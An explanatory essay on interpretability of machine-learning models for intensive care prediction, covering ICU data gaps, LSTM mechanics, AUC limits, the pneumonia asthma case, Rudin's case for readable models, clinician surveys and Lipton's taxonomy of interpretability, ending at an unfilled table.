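# Interpretability of deep learning in intensive care prediction: the black-box critique, Lipton's objections and clinical trust

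## Intensive care data, deep prediction models and the black-box complaint

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Monitors and nurses record their condition around the clock, and researchers use these records to train computer models that predict which patients will die, develop sepsis or soon get worse. Some of these models are deep neural networks, which have thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on past cases until the outputs match what happened to the patients. Critics call such a network a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Clinicians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much this should matter to a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction.

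### What an intensive care record contains

*Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) uses public records of 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems. The records have one row for each hour of a patient's stay and columns for 8 vital signs, 26 laboratory tests and 6 facts about the patient and the admission. On average, 71.9% of the values are missing. For 25 of the 26 laboratory tests, more than 90% of the patient-hours have no result. The typical gap between one laboratory measurement and the next is five hours, and the longest is 326 hours, nearly two weeks.

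Some intensive care measurements are missing far more often than others. A bedside monitor records heart rate automatically, but someone has to order a blood test and draw the blood. In a Swiss dataset that *IGNITE* (2024) describes, heart rate is missing from 1.4% of samples and systolic pressure in the arteries from 11.2%. Arterial lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, is missing from 90.7%.

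So the gaps carry information about what the staff thought. *Critical Transitions in Intensive Care Units* (2019) reports that patients in septic shock had their heart rate recorded 20.2 times a day, against 9.8 for patients without sepsis. For breathing rate the figures were 20.5 and 4.4. Someone could make a fair guess at which patients were sicker by counting the entries, without looking at the values. The drug columns also reflect staff judgment, since each entry marks a treatment that a doctor chose.

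Researchers can give a model such a table nearly unchanged (raw ICU data), or first reduce it to hand-designed features, such as the highest heart rate of the first day.

### One patient, two calculations

Long before they had neural networks, doctors summarised these patients' condition with severity scores, which add up points for a few abnormal measurements. The best known for adults is SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4. Its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to make predictions (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025, *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*), but high totals turned out to be associated with death.

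The Phoenix score of 2024 is for children, and DeWitt, Russell and colleagues (2024) print its full table of points in *phoenix*. An invented patient, a four-year-old girl, has a suspected infection, is breathing without help and is receiving no drugs to support her blood pressure. At her age, a mean arterial pressure of 45 mmHg or more scores no points, a pressure from 32 up to 45 scores one, and anything lower scores two. A lactate below 5 mmol/L scores no points, a lactate from 5 up to 11 scores one, and a lactate of 11 or above scores two. Heart rate is not part of the score, and a missing value adds no points.

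In her first hour her heart rate is 120, her pressure 62 and her lactate 1.8. In the second hour the heart rate is 131 and the pressure 58, and in the third 144 and 53, with no new lactate in either. In the fourth hour they reach 158 and 47, and a fresh lactate comes back at 4.6. In the fifth they are 166 and 43, with a lactate of 5.4. Her score for the five hours runs 0, 0, 0, 0, 2. Two points together with a suspected infection amount to sepsis, and because the points are cardiovascular, to septic shock. Anyone at the bedside can check this on their fingers, and can also work out that a pressure of 45 would have left her at one point. But the total stayed at zero for four hours while her heart sped up and her pressure sagged. (Phoenix exists to define sepsis, not to give early warning of it, and no competent doctor would have sat waiting for the second point.)

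A recurrent network takes the same five hours as a sequence. Because it needs a number in every box, a programmer first fills the gaps, for instance by carrying the lactate of 1.8 forward into hours two and three. The common design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its memory is a list of numbers, say 128 of them, called cells. Each hour every cell changes by the same rule:

new value = (forget gate × old value) + (input gate × candidate)

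The forget gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of its old value a cell keeps. The candidate is a number between −1 and 1, and the input gate sets how much of it the cell adds. The network computes all three from the current measurements and the previous hour's outputs from all 128 cells, using weights learned in training. A third gate sets how much of each cell's value passes to the next hour's calculations and to the final layer, which turns the 128 outputs into a probability.

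Suppose one cell stands at 0.30 after the girl's third hour. In the fourth, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.6, so the cell moves to 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.57. This value blends three measurements over four hours, in proportions that depended on the other 127 cells. It is not a heart rate, a pressure or a count of the hours of decline. A different child, with a slow pulse and a lactate that had been high all day, could reach 0.57 in the same cell. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the final prediction, so it never ties a cell to a medical idea. An engineer could even swap two cells along with their weights without changing any prediction. A cell may still happen to follow something a nurse would recognise, but training does not guarantee it.

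Together, the cells hold a compressed history so that a heart rate of 158 can lead to a different predicted risk if it has risen from 120 than if it has fallen from 180.

### What the models predict, and what AUC measures

Death is the most common prediction target in AI research on intensive care. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for adult ICUs, of which 403 tried to predict death and 396 tried to predict complications. Far fewer dealt with length of stay, readmission or diagnosis. Sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, has a large literature of its own, and "deterioration" is a looser label for events such as circulatory collapse. Only 25 of the 1,263 studies put a model into a working clinical environment,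 and none of those 25 tried to predict death.

Nearly all such studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Since AUC depends only on the order of the patients, a model could divide every risk by ten and keep its AUC, though its probabilities would be badly wrong. AUC also doesn't measure how many alarms are false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, on 227,091 adult encounters at four American health systems. The encounters included emergency and general hospital patients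 as well as ICU patients. The AUC was high, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92. But with the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis, because sepsis was rare.

Models with similar AUCs can also flag different patients. Siddappa and colleagues filled the gaps in their records by nine different methods, trained the same kind of model on each version, and had each model flag the tenth of patients at highest risk of sepsis. They then compared eight of the versions in pairs. In 22 of the 28 pairs the two AUCs did not differ significantly, yet only 52 to 75% of the patients flagged by either model were flagged by both. This happens because reshuffling the scores among patients without sepsis does not change the AUC, and those patients make up about seven in ten of those flagged.

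### From Los Angeles to the models of 2026

*Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lipton, Kale and colleagues, 2015) was the first published test of LSTMs on raw clinical measurements from intensive care. Zachary Lipton, David Kale and Charles Elkan were computer scientists at Californian universities, and their co-author Randall Wetzel worked at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, which supplied the records of 10,401 stays in its intensive care unit. Each stay had up to 13 variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure, glucose and urine output. The task was to identify which of 128 common diagnoses the doctors had entered for the stay.

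The team averaged the measurements within each hour and filled gaps from the nearest earlier or later reading. Where a variable was absent for the whole stay, they used a normal value, because they reasoned that clinicians often skip a test when they expect nothing wrong. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016), which studied the gaps themselves, reported that glucose was missing from 92.7% of the hours, so most of its hourly values had to be filled in. Filling backwards from later readings also leaks future information into the past. The team accepted this because they were labelling completed stays, and they said the method would be unsuitable for forecasting.

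A bare LSTM did rather poorly. Its AUC averaged 0.757 over the 128 diagnoses, below the 0.764 of logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on 143 hand-designed features. The team then trained the network to predict the diagnoses at every hour instead of only at the end, so that each step received its own correction. They also switched off random connections during training, a standard guard against memorising the cases. The improved LSTM reached 0.8075, against 0.8030 for an ordinary neural network on the hand-designed features, a thin margin on a test set of about a thousand stays. It therefore matched expert feature design while working from the raw series. Of the ten diagnoses it ranked most likely, about 1.2 were correct on average, where a typical patient had 2.3.

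A later study from the same hospital shows the value of memory more clearly. In *Dynamic Mortality Risk Predictions in Pediatric Critical Care Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Aczon, Ledbetter and colleagues (2017) used an LSTM to predict the risk of death from about 300 variables. After twelve hours of data, its AUC was 0.934. Two established scores for children, PIM 2 and PRISM 3, had AUCs of 0.863 and 0.880 with far fewer variables. A network without memory, given only a snapshot of the same 300 variables, had an AUC of 0.888. The patient's history evidently improves prediction, though the 2015 result suggests that an expert can supply much of that history by hand, as slopes and extremes.

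Boosted trees are more common in this field than the deep networks on which the debate focuses. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, sorted 75 studies of adult ICU patients with sepsis by their main model. Boosted trees were the main model in 44 studies, random forests and similar ensembles in 12, and deep learning in 6. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Siddappa and colleagues used 100 trees, each up to five questions deep, which is already more than a person can hold in mind.

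The deep models have meanwhile grown more varied. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) paired an LSTM for the measurements with a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, for the written notes. Their LSTM takes in 76 numbers an hour, including 0/1 missingness indicators that mark whether a value is real or filled in. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained one large network on long sequences of hospital events, then adapted it to 18 prediction tasks.

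### Three sources of opacity

The term "black box" tends to blur the different reasons a doctor may be unable to follow a model. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an essay on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, uses Jenna Burrell's 2016 distinction between concealment, lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between the mathematics and human reasoning.

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018 and used by hundreds of hospitals, was fairly simple, but its workings were hidden because it was proprietary. It was a logistic regression, similar in form to a severity score with finer-grained points. Publishing the weights would have let anyone who knew a little statistics understand how it worked. Doctors without that knowledge could have gained it from a course.

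Neither remedy works on the Los Angeles LSTM. Its published equations imply that the best version has about 220,000 learned weights. Someone with every weight and a degree in machine learning could check any single multiplication and still be unable to explain why the network rated one diagnosis more likely than another. The black-box complaint is about this opacity, which applies to a free, fully published model as much as to a commercial one.

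The complaint appears throughout the clinical literature, usually as one of several listed obstacles. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, list limited explainability among the obstacles to bedside use, along with poor data, too little prospective testing and poor fit with clinical routine. Researchers have worked on some of these obstacles much more than others. Of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed, 64 offered some explanation of the model and three evaluated the model prospectively. The explanations were mostly feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the prediction after the model has made it.

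The black-box complaint is that doctors should not base a patient's treatment on a calculation that nobody can inspect. Lipton replied, the year after the Los Angeles study, that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning and that a linear model is not always easier to understand than a deep one. The testing view is that trust should depend on evidence that the predictions remain accurate for new patients and benefit them, whether or not anyone can explain how the model works.

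## The case against models nobody can inspect

People who object to black boxes in medicine worry that a model can predict very well on past patients and still contain a flaw that would hurt future ones, and that nobody will find the flaw in time unless somebody can inspect the model. They don't usually say that the models are inaccurate. Their best-known example is a neural network that researchers trained in the 1990s to predict deaths from pneumonia and then decided not to use.

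### The asthma rule

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia has to choose between admitting the patient and prescribing antibiotics to take at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could identify the patients who would be safe at home. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, and the plan was to admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

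Rich Caruana worked on that project and, two decades later, described it with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another their advantage was about 0.02. Another method they tested produced if-then rules that anyone could read. Caruana (2017) recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

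At the next project meeting, the team asked the doctors why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma tend to watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and those who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care. The fast, aggressive treatment worked so well that it more than offset the added danger from asthma.

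So the rule was true of patients who had received this treatment, but the project's aim was to use the rule to decide who would receive the treatment. A doctor who trusted the prediction of low risk would send an asthmatic patient home without the care that had lowered the risk for earlier patients.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the larger of the project's two datasets, which covered 14,199 inpatients from 78 American hospitals. To draw conclusions about home treatment, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They stated this assumption openly, but it does not hold for patients with asthma.

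The team judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

### The flaws that nobody had found

The asthma problem alone would not have ruled out the network. Caruana and colleagues list three possible repairs: retrain it without the asthmatic patients, remove asthma from the inputs, or relabel the asthmatics as deaths. The team was worried because they had found the flaw by luck, through a different model, and could not tell what else the network had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but there the team could see the weight and change it from negative to positive.

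Ordinary testing would not have caught the error either. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care, so a model that rated asthmatics as low risk would have scored better in testing.

Later evidence supports the team's caution. When Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the old records, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana later reported the same pattern for heart disease. The researchers suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care, but have not confirmed it. The rule-based system of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had known to check for those patterns.

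However, nobody showed that the network had learned the asthma rule. The 2015 account says it "certainly" had, and the 2017 account says the team was "pretty sure". The inference is reasonable, since two simpler methods found the pattern in the same project. But anyone with a copy of the network could have tested it without understanding its internals, by giving it the same patients twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predicted risks. Neither account mentions anyone doing this. The larger dataset had 46 inputs, so the team could even have tested each one this way, though testing all 1,035 possible pairs would have been more work.

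The team also gave up less accuracy than the famous figures suggest. The 0.86 and 0.77 match a 2005 study in which Cooper and colleagues tested models on 686 patients. The models predicted death and other bad outcomes, including severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients instead of 1,601, and the researchers suspected that their way of choosing its inputs had harmed the final version. The readable rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network. In the 1997 study, which used the larger dataset, Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other. Rejecting the network therefore sacrificed fairly little accuracy, so the decision offers little guidance for cases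 where the opaque model is much better.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted the network's accuracy without its opacity, and used an additive model with pairwise terms. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can be any number. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, which can be drawn as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The additive model builds its curves from small decision trees, so they can bend, jump or stay flat as the data require. The program fits the single curves first, then searches the remaining errors for useful pairs. For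 pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 terms in all.

To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads off the points on the vertical one. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. For an invented 86-year-old patient with such a fever and all other terms at zero, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1.0 = −0.85, a risk of about 30%. At age 45 the same fever gives −2.2 − 0.27 + 1.0 = −1.47, or about 19%. Every number in this sum is labelled, unlike the 0.57 in the memory cell of a recurrent network.

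Doctors can also edit the model directly. Asthma is either present or absent, so its graph has only two points. A doctor who distrusts the graph can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

The curves can also expose oddities in the records that an AUC would not reveal. The heart rate curve showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

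On the 4,352 test patients, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the same model without pairwise terms, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. Much of the lead over logistic regression seems to come from the free shape of the additive model's curves. Logistic regression used ranges, such as age bands, that medical experts had drawn up, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it was limited to the same ranges. According to Caruana, the additive model was as accurate as the best of the old networks. The dataset had only one value per input for each patient, so these results don't show whether readable models are as accurate as other models on hourly intensive care records.

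### Where reading and editing fall short

Someone has to recognise a pattern as wrong before anyone can remove it. The asthma pattern was easy to recognise because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. The age curve is harder to judge. Risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell why. They suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and that the second may reflect doctors treating the very old differently or be an accident of the fitting. Some patterns may not appear as a curve at all. None of the 46 inputs records pregnancy, so if pregnant women had received special care, the effect would have appeared only faintly, if at all, in the terms for age and gender.

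Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. The pneumonia records also contain wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of the patient's diseases that includes asthma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompt treatment lowers an asthmatic's score by 0.5, and that training has assigned 0.3 of this to asthma and 0.2 to wheezing. Setting the asthma term to zero leaves the 0.2 in place. Deleting the asthma column and retraining may be worse, because the wheezing term can then absorb some of the missing 0.3. Caruana says that removing such variables from the data does not solve the problem, and recommends keeping them and editing the finished model. This presumably helps because the asthma term can capture as much of the effect as possible before the edit, though it may not capture all of it.

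Even when a model perfectly isolates the effect of asthma in one term, the records don't give the doctor a correct value to replace it with. The doctor would need to know how likely an asthmatic with pneumonia is to die if treated at home, and the records contain nobody treated at home. Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical. The doctor therefore has to replace the misleading number with an expert's guess, which is probably better but doesn't come from the data.

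An additive model can be too large to inspect in full. Caruana and colleagues also built one with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it matched boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783. The terms had too many graphs for anyone to study, so the researchers sorted them by how much each added to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk, the top four terms were the number of hospital stays ever, in the last year, in the last six months and in the last three months. These counts include many of the same stays, so deleting one would leave most of the effect in place. A sorted list is a good way to check one prediction, but not the whole model.

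The asthma pattern turned up in the rules, in logistic regression and in the additive model, so neural networks cannot be the cause. Caruana attributes it to the data and adds that whether it is a fault depends on how the model is used. An insurer setting aside money for future care would want a model that predicts that asthmatics with pneumonia usually survive. The case against black boxes is therefore narrower than the story first suggests, because opacity would have hidden the error from the people about to act on it but did not cause it.

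### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, extends this caution to high-stakes decisions in general. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people making such decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. She mainly objects to keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation, a second account of why the model predicted what it did.

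Rudin argues that if such an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even perfect agreement on predictions would not show that the two rely on the same inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that a linear model could still pick it up because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

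She also points out that people often have information that the model does not use. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to allow for this themselves, though many may not realise it. A doctor faces the same problem when a family mentions something that is not in the record. The doctor can see whether a points score already accounts for it, but with a black box it is hard to know how far to adjust the risk.

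Rudin disputes the usual reply that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth at least for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She made much larger gains by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again.

Her explanation for why accurate, readable models should exist uses what she calls the Rashomon set, meaning all the models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best. A limited amount of data usually can't single out one winner, so this set is often large and its members make different predictions. A large and varied set probably includes something simple. Rudin presents this as a likely theory, not a proof, and admits that the simple model may be hard to find. One of her methods looks for the list of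 rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the method includes a rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Florida, the method found a list of three rules that predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

The 2015 Los Angeles study only partly supports this argument. Hand-designed features made an ordinary neural network perform almost as well as the LSTM, but they did not do the same for logistic regression.

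Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Equal performance is hard to establish. The 1997 study by Cooper and colleagues estimated how many patients a future study would need to distinguish the performance of logistic regression from that of each rival model. The estimates ranged from about 27,000 to 2.6 million and averaged about 450,000. Few hospitals could run a study large enough to settle the question, so the result would often depend on who bears the burden of proof, which Rudin places on the seller of the black box.

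More recent versions of the argument allow for deep networks. In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) endorse Rudin's view but accept that simple scores may lose accuracy on complex data. They recommend networks with a readable structure. A neural additive model learns a separate curve for each input, which a doctor can inspect. A concept bottleneck model must pass its information through quantities that people recognise, which ties it to medical ideas in a way that an LSTM's memory cells are not. A prototype model compares the patient with typical earlier cases, much as Rudin's group did with pictures of birds. Bektaş and Gönen also want even readable models to be tested on patients from other institutions.

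### What intensive care staff say

Intensive care doctors also have objections that are more about their work than the mathematics. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) set out arguments on both sides in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* In favour of explanation, they warn of "decision paralysis", in which a doctor under pressure who cannot see the reason for a warning may hesitate to act on it or dismiss it. They ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on a model they do not fully understand, or explain those decisions to a family. And because sepsis and kidney failure vary so much from patient to patient, a risk score alone gives little idea of what to treat. They also mention a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor, which could make the model unreliable if visiting habits change.

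Abgrall and colleagues open with a survey in which 71% of intensive care professionals either disagreed or were unsure that AI can be used reliably in their decisions. This is weaker evidence against black boxes than it looks, because the figure combines those two groups and the question was about reliability, not understanding. They offer distrust of black boxes only as a possible cause, alongside ordinary wariness of anything new.

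A larger survey, *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026), asked about opacity more directly. It analysed 510 questionnaires from 2023 and found that 68.4% of respondents would refuse a decision-support system if they could not transparently reproduce its rule. Yet 94.7% were willing to use AI decision support, and 79.4% would accept a system that adjusted a ventilator automatically. Respondents were also sceptical for other reasons, with 64.9% citing a lack of validation studies and 77.3% citing disappointment with earlier digital tools. *Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) likewise found generally positive views of AI in interviews with 59 intensive care professionals in 24 countries.

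The survey by Theilen and colleagues went to nearly 39,000 email addresses and to social media, so the doctors who completed it probably care about AI more than most. What they say they would refuse may also differ from what they do at work. One of the two AI products they named most often was the Hypotension Prediction Index, which uses the shape of the arterial pressure wave to warn of falling blood pressure. Abgrall and colleagues cite it as an example of a model whose output has no straightforward physiological explanation. Respondents with some knowledge or experience of AI in clinical practice were less likely to reject an algorithm they could not retrace, with odds about 0.4 times those of the others. Familiarity may weaken the objection, or the people who object most may have avoided such systems.

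## Lipton's case that interpretability has no single meaning

In the survey by Theilen and colleagues, about two-thirds of respondents said they would refuse a system whose rule they could not transparently reproduce. Some may have pictured calculating the risk by hand, while others would have been content with a sensible reason. Zachary Lipton, who helped build the Los Angeles LSTM, argues that calls for interpretability mix up several different requests, and that nobody can tell whether a model satisfies them until the people asking say what they mean.

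Lipton first made this argument in 2015, as a doctoral student, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an essay published on the data science website KDnuggets. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) classified the field's motives and methods. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) criticised both the researchers who promote interpretable models and the sceptics who dismiss the idea.

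### What a test score leaves out

Anyone can measure even an opaque model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happened. People who know that a model is accurate still ask whether it is interpretable, so the KDnuggets essay concludes that interpretability must be something other than accuracy. In 2016 Lipton went further, arguing that people who see a good test score and still want an interpretation must want something that the score leaves out.

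Lipton thinks that demands for interpretability arise when a model's training objective does not match the real consequences of using it. Some goals are hard to express as a number. A hiring algorithm, for example, should choose productive staff ethically and legally, but programmers can easily train it only to choose productive staff. A mismatch can also arise when people use a model in a different place from where its training data came from.

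Lipton noticed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. After comparing the papers, he concluded that there was no agreed definition, not even an unwritten one, so the claims only sounded scientific.

### Five things people want

Many papers say that people need interpretability to trust a model, and Lipton distinguishes several meanings of "trust". If it means confidence that a model predicts well, a high enough test score should be sufficient, and interpretability adds nothing. Trust can also mean feeling at ease, as a nurse may with a points score she understands, even if understanding it never changes what she does. A third meaning is confidence that the model will still serve its real purpose when conditions at the bedside differ from those in the training records. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime accurately but leads police to keep returning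 to neighbourhoods they already over-police.

Trust can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a doctor misses 10 of 100 septic patients. A model that misses the same 10 could take over without any more being missed, and a doctor who checked its work would catch nobody extra. If another model misses 10 patients the doctor would have recognised easily, the unit should keep the doctor watching, because the two together could in principle catch all 100. A hospital can find out which kind of model it has by comparing the model's errors with the doctor's case by case, without understanding how the model works.

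People also hope that a model will reveal causes. But prediction models learn only which things occur together. A model for intensive care may learn that patients on noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, die more often, when the reason is that doctors give it to the sickest. Even a tiny linear model can get the direction of an effect wrong. Sontag, in *Interpretability of machine learning models*, a lecture at MIT that reuses many of Lipton's slides, derives this with algebra, and invented numbers show how it happens. Three groups of patients have illnesses of severity 1, 2 and 3. Their danger score is the square of the severity, and a drug lowers it by 2. Doctors give the drug only to the sickest group, so the scores are 1, 4 and 9 − 2 = 7. An analyst then fits the model

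score = a × severity + b × drug

The two untreated groups fix a at 1.8. This gives only 5.4 for the sickest group, so the best fit has b = +1.6 to bring the total up to 7. The positive b makes a helpful drug appear harmful, even though the model has only two weights and anyone can read them.

People also want transferability, meaning that a model keeps working when conditions change, for example if an intensive care unit starts measuring lactate in every patient instead of only the worrying ones. Lipton's example is the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. Medical records can change quickly. Sontag shows a wound care case in which a model could tell records made in 2013 from earlier ones with an AUC of 0.98.

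Sometimes a model is meant to inform a person who will make the decision, and Lipton calls this goal informativeness. He gives the example of a student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The name of a conference alone doesn't help her much, because she can't combine it with what she already knows. Similarly, a 40% risk of death is less useful to an intensive care doctor than the same figure with the records of similar past patients, several of whom turned out to have a perforated bowel. Those records can help the doctor without showing how the model works.

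Finally, people want fair decisions. If two patients need the last free bed, a high AUC gives little assurance that the model ranking them treats patients of different races alike. European rules on automated decisions led Lipton to add that people should be able to contest a decision. An explanation helps them do this only if its claims can be shown to be false and the decision can then be changed. For example, if a model ranks a patient lower because of a recorded lung disease, the family can point out that the patient has never had it.

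A method that serves one of these goals may not serve another. For example, the records of similar patients may be very informative to a doctor without helping them judge whether the model is fair.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides the proposed ways of making models interpretable into transparency, which is about how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is about what else people can learn from it.

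The strictest kind of transparency is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. People will disagree about what is reasonable, but Lipton thinks the limits of human patience keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work that one prediction takes. A decision tree can contain 1,023 questions even if each prediction uses only ten. He therefore denies that linear models, rule lists and trees are interpretable by nature, since a long enough rule list is harder to follow than a small neural network.

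Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that people can understand. Linear models may be less decomposable than they seem. Each weight belongs to one input, but its value depends on which other inputs the model includes. Lipton points out that the weight linking flu vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In the diabetes model that the KDnuggets essay describes, sugar intake may even get a negative weight if blood glucose is also an input. A linear model is also not decomposable if its inputs are complicated formulas.

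Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the training methods for deep networks work well, but that nobody understands why or can guarantee that they will work on a new problem. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, suggest that some of this lack of understanding may be permanent. They compare training to complex natural systems, in which a small difference at the start can grow into a large one. Training depends on the random starting weights, on feedback from each adjustment to the next, and on the training data, and removing these features would change how networks learn. This matters to a hospital that retrains its model every year, though Lipton admits in his KDnuggets essay that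 people outside machine learning rarely have training in mind when they ask for interpretability.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Suppose an LSTM predicts a high risk of septic shock for the hypothetical four-year-old whose heart rate rose and blood pressure fell over five hours. Lipton describes four ways to explain such a prediction afterwards.

A second model could explain the first model's prediction in a sentence about falling blood pressure and rising lactate. Researchers train such models to imitate explanations that people have given, so the sentence may be plausible without describing how the first model made its prediction. The 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that researchers had mostly avoided saying what would make such an explanation correct, and sometimes just asked people which explanation they preferred.

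An engineer could instead draw a map with a dot for every child, placing dots close together if the network's memory cells hold similar values for those children. A doctor might then see that the girl's dot lies among those of children who went into shock. Lipton has the same worry about pictures, because researchers tend to judge them by their appeal.

A local explanation shows how the prediction would change if one of the patient's measurements changed slightly. For images, this produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the prediction. The explanation holds only for that exact input, and changing one pixel can produce a very different map. A related method fits a small linear model to the network's predictions for slightly altered versions of the same patient's data.

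The engineer could also find the earlier children whose memory values were closest to hers, much as doctors cite past cases to support a treatment.

People's accounts of their own decisions are also post-hoc explanations. In the 2016 paper, Lipton writes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that they may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

### A score, two models and a doctor

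The table applies Lipton's definitions to four ways of judging a patient. The logistic regression has a thousand features, many of them correlated and some hand-designed. The LSTM, like the one from Los Angeles, has about 220,000 weights.

| | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
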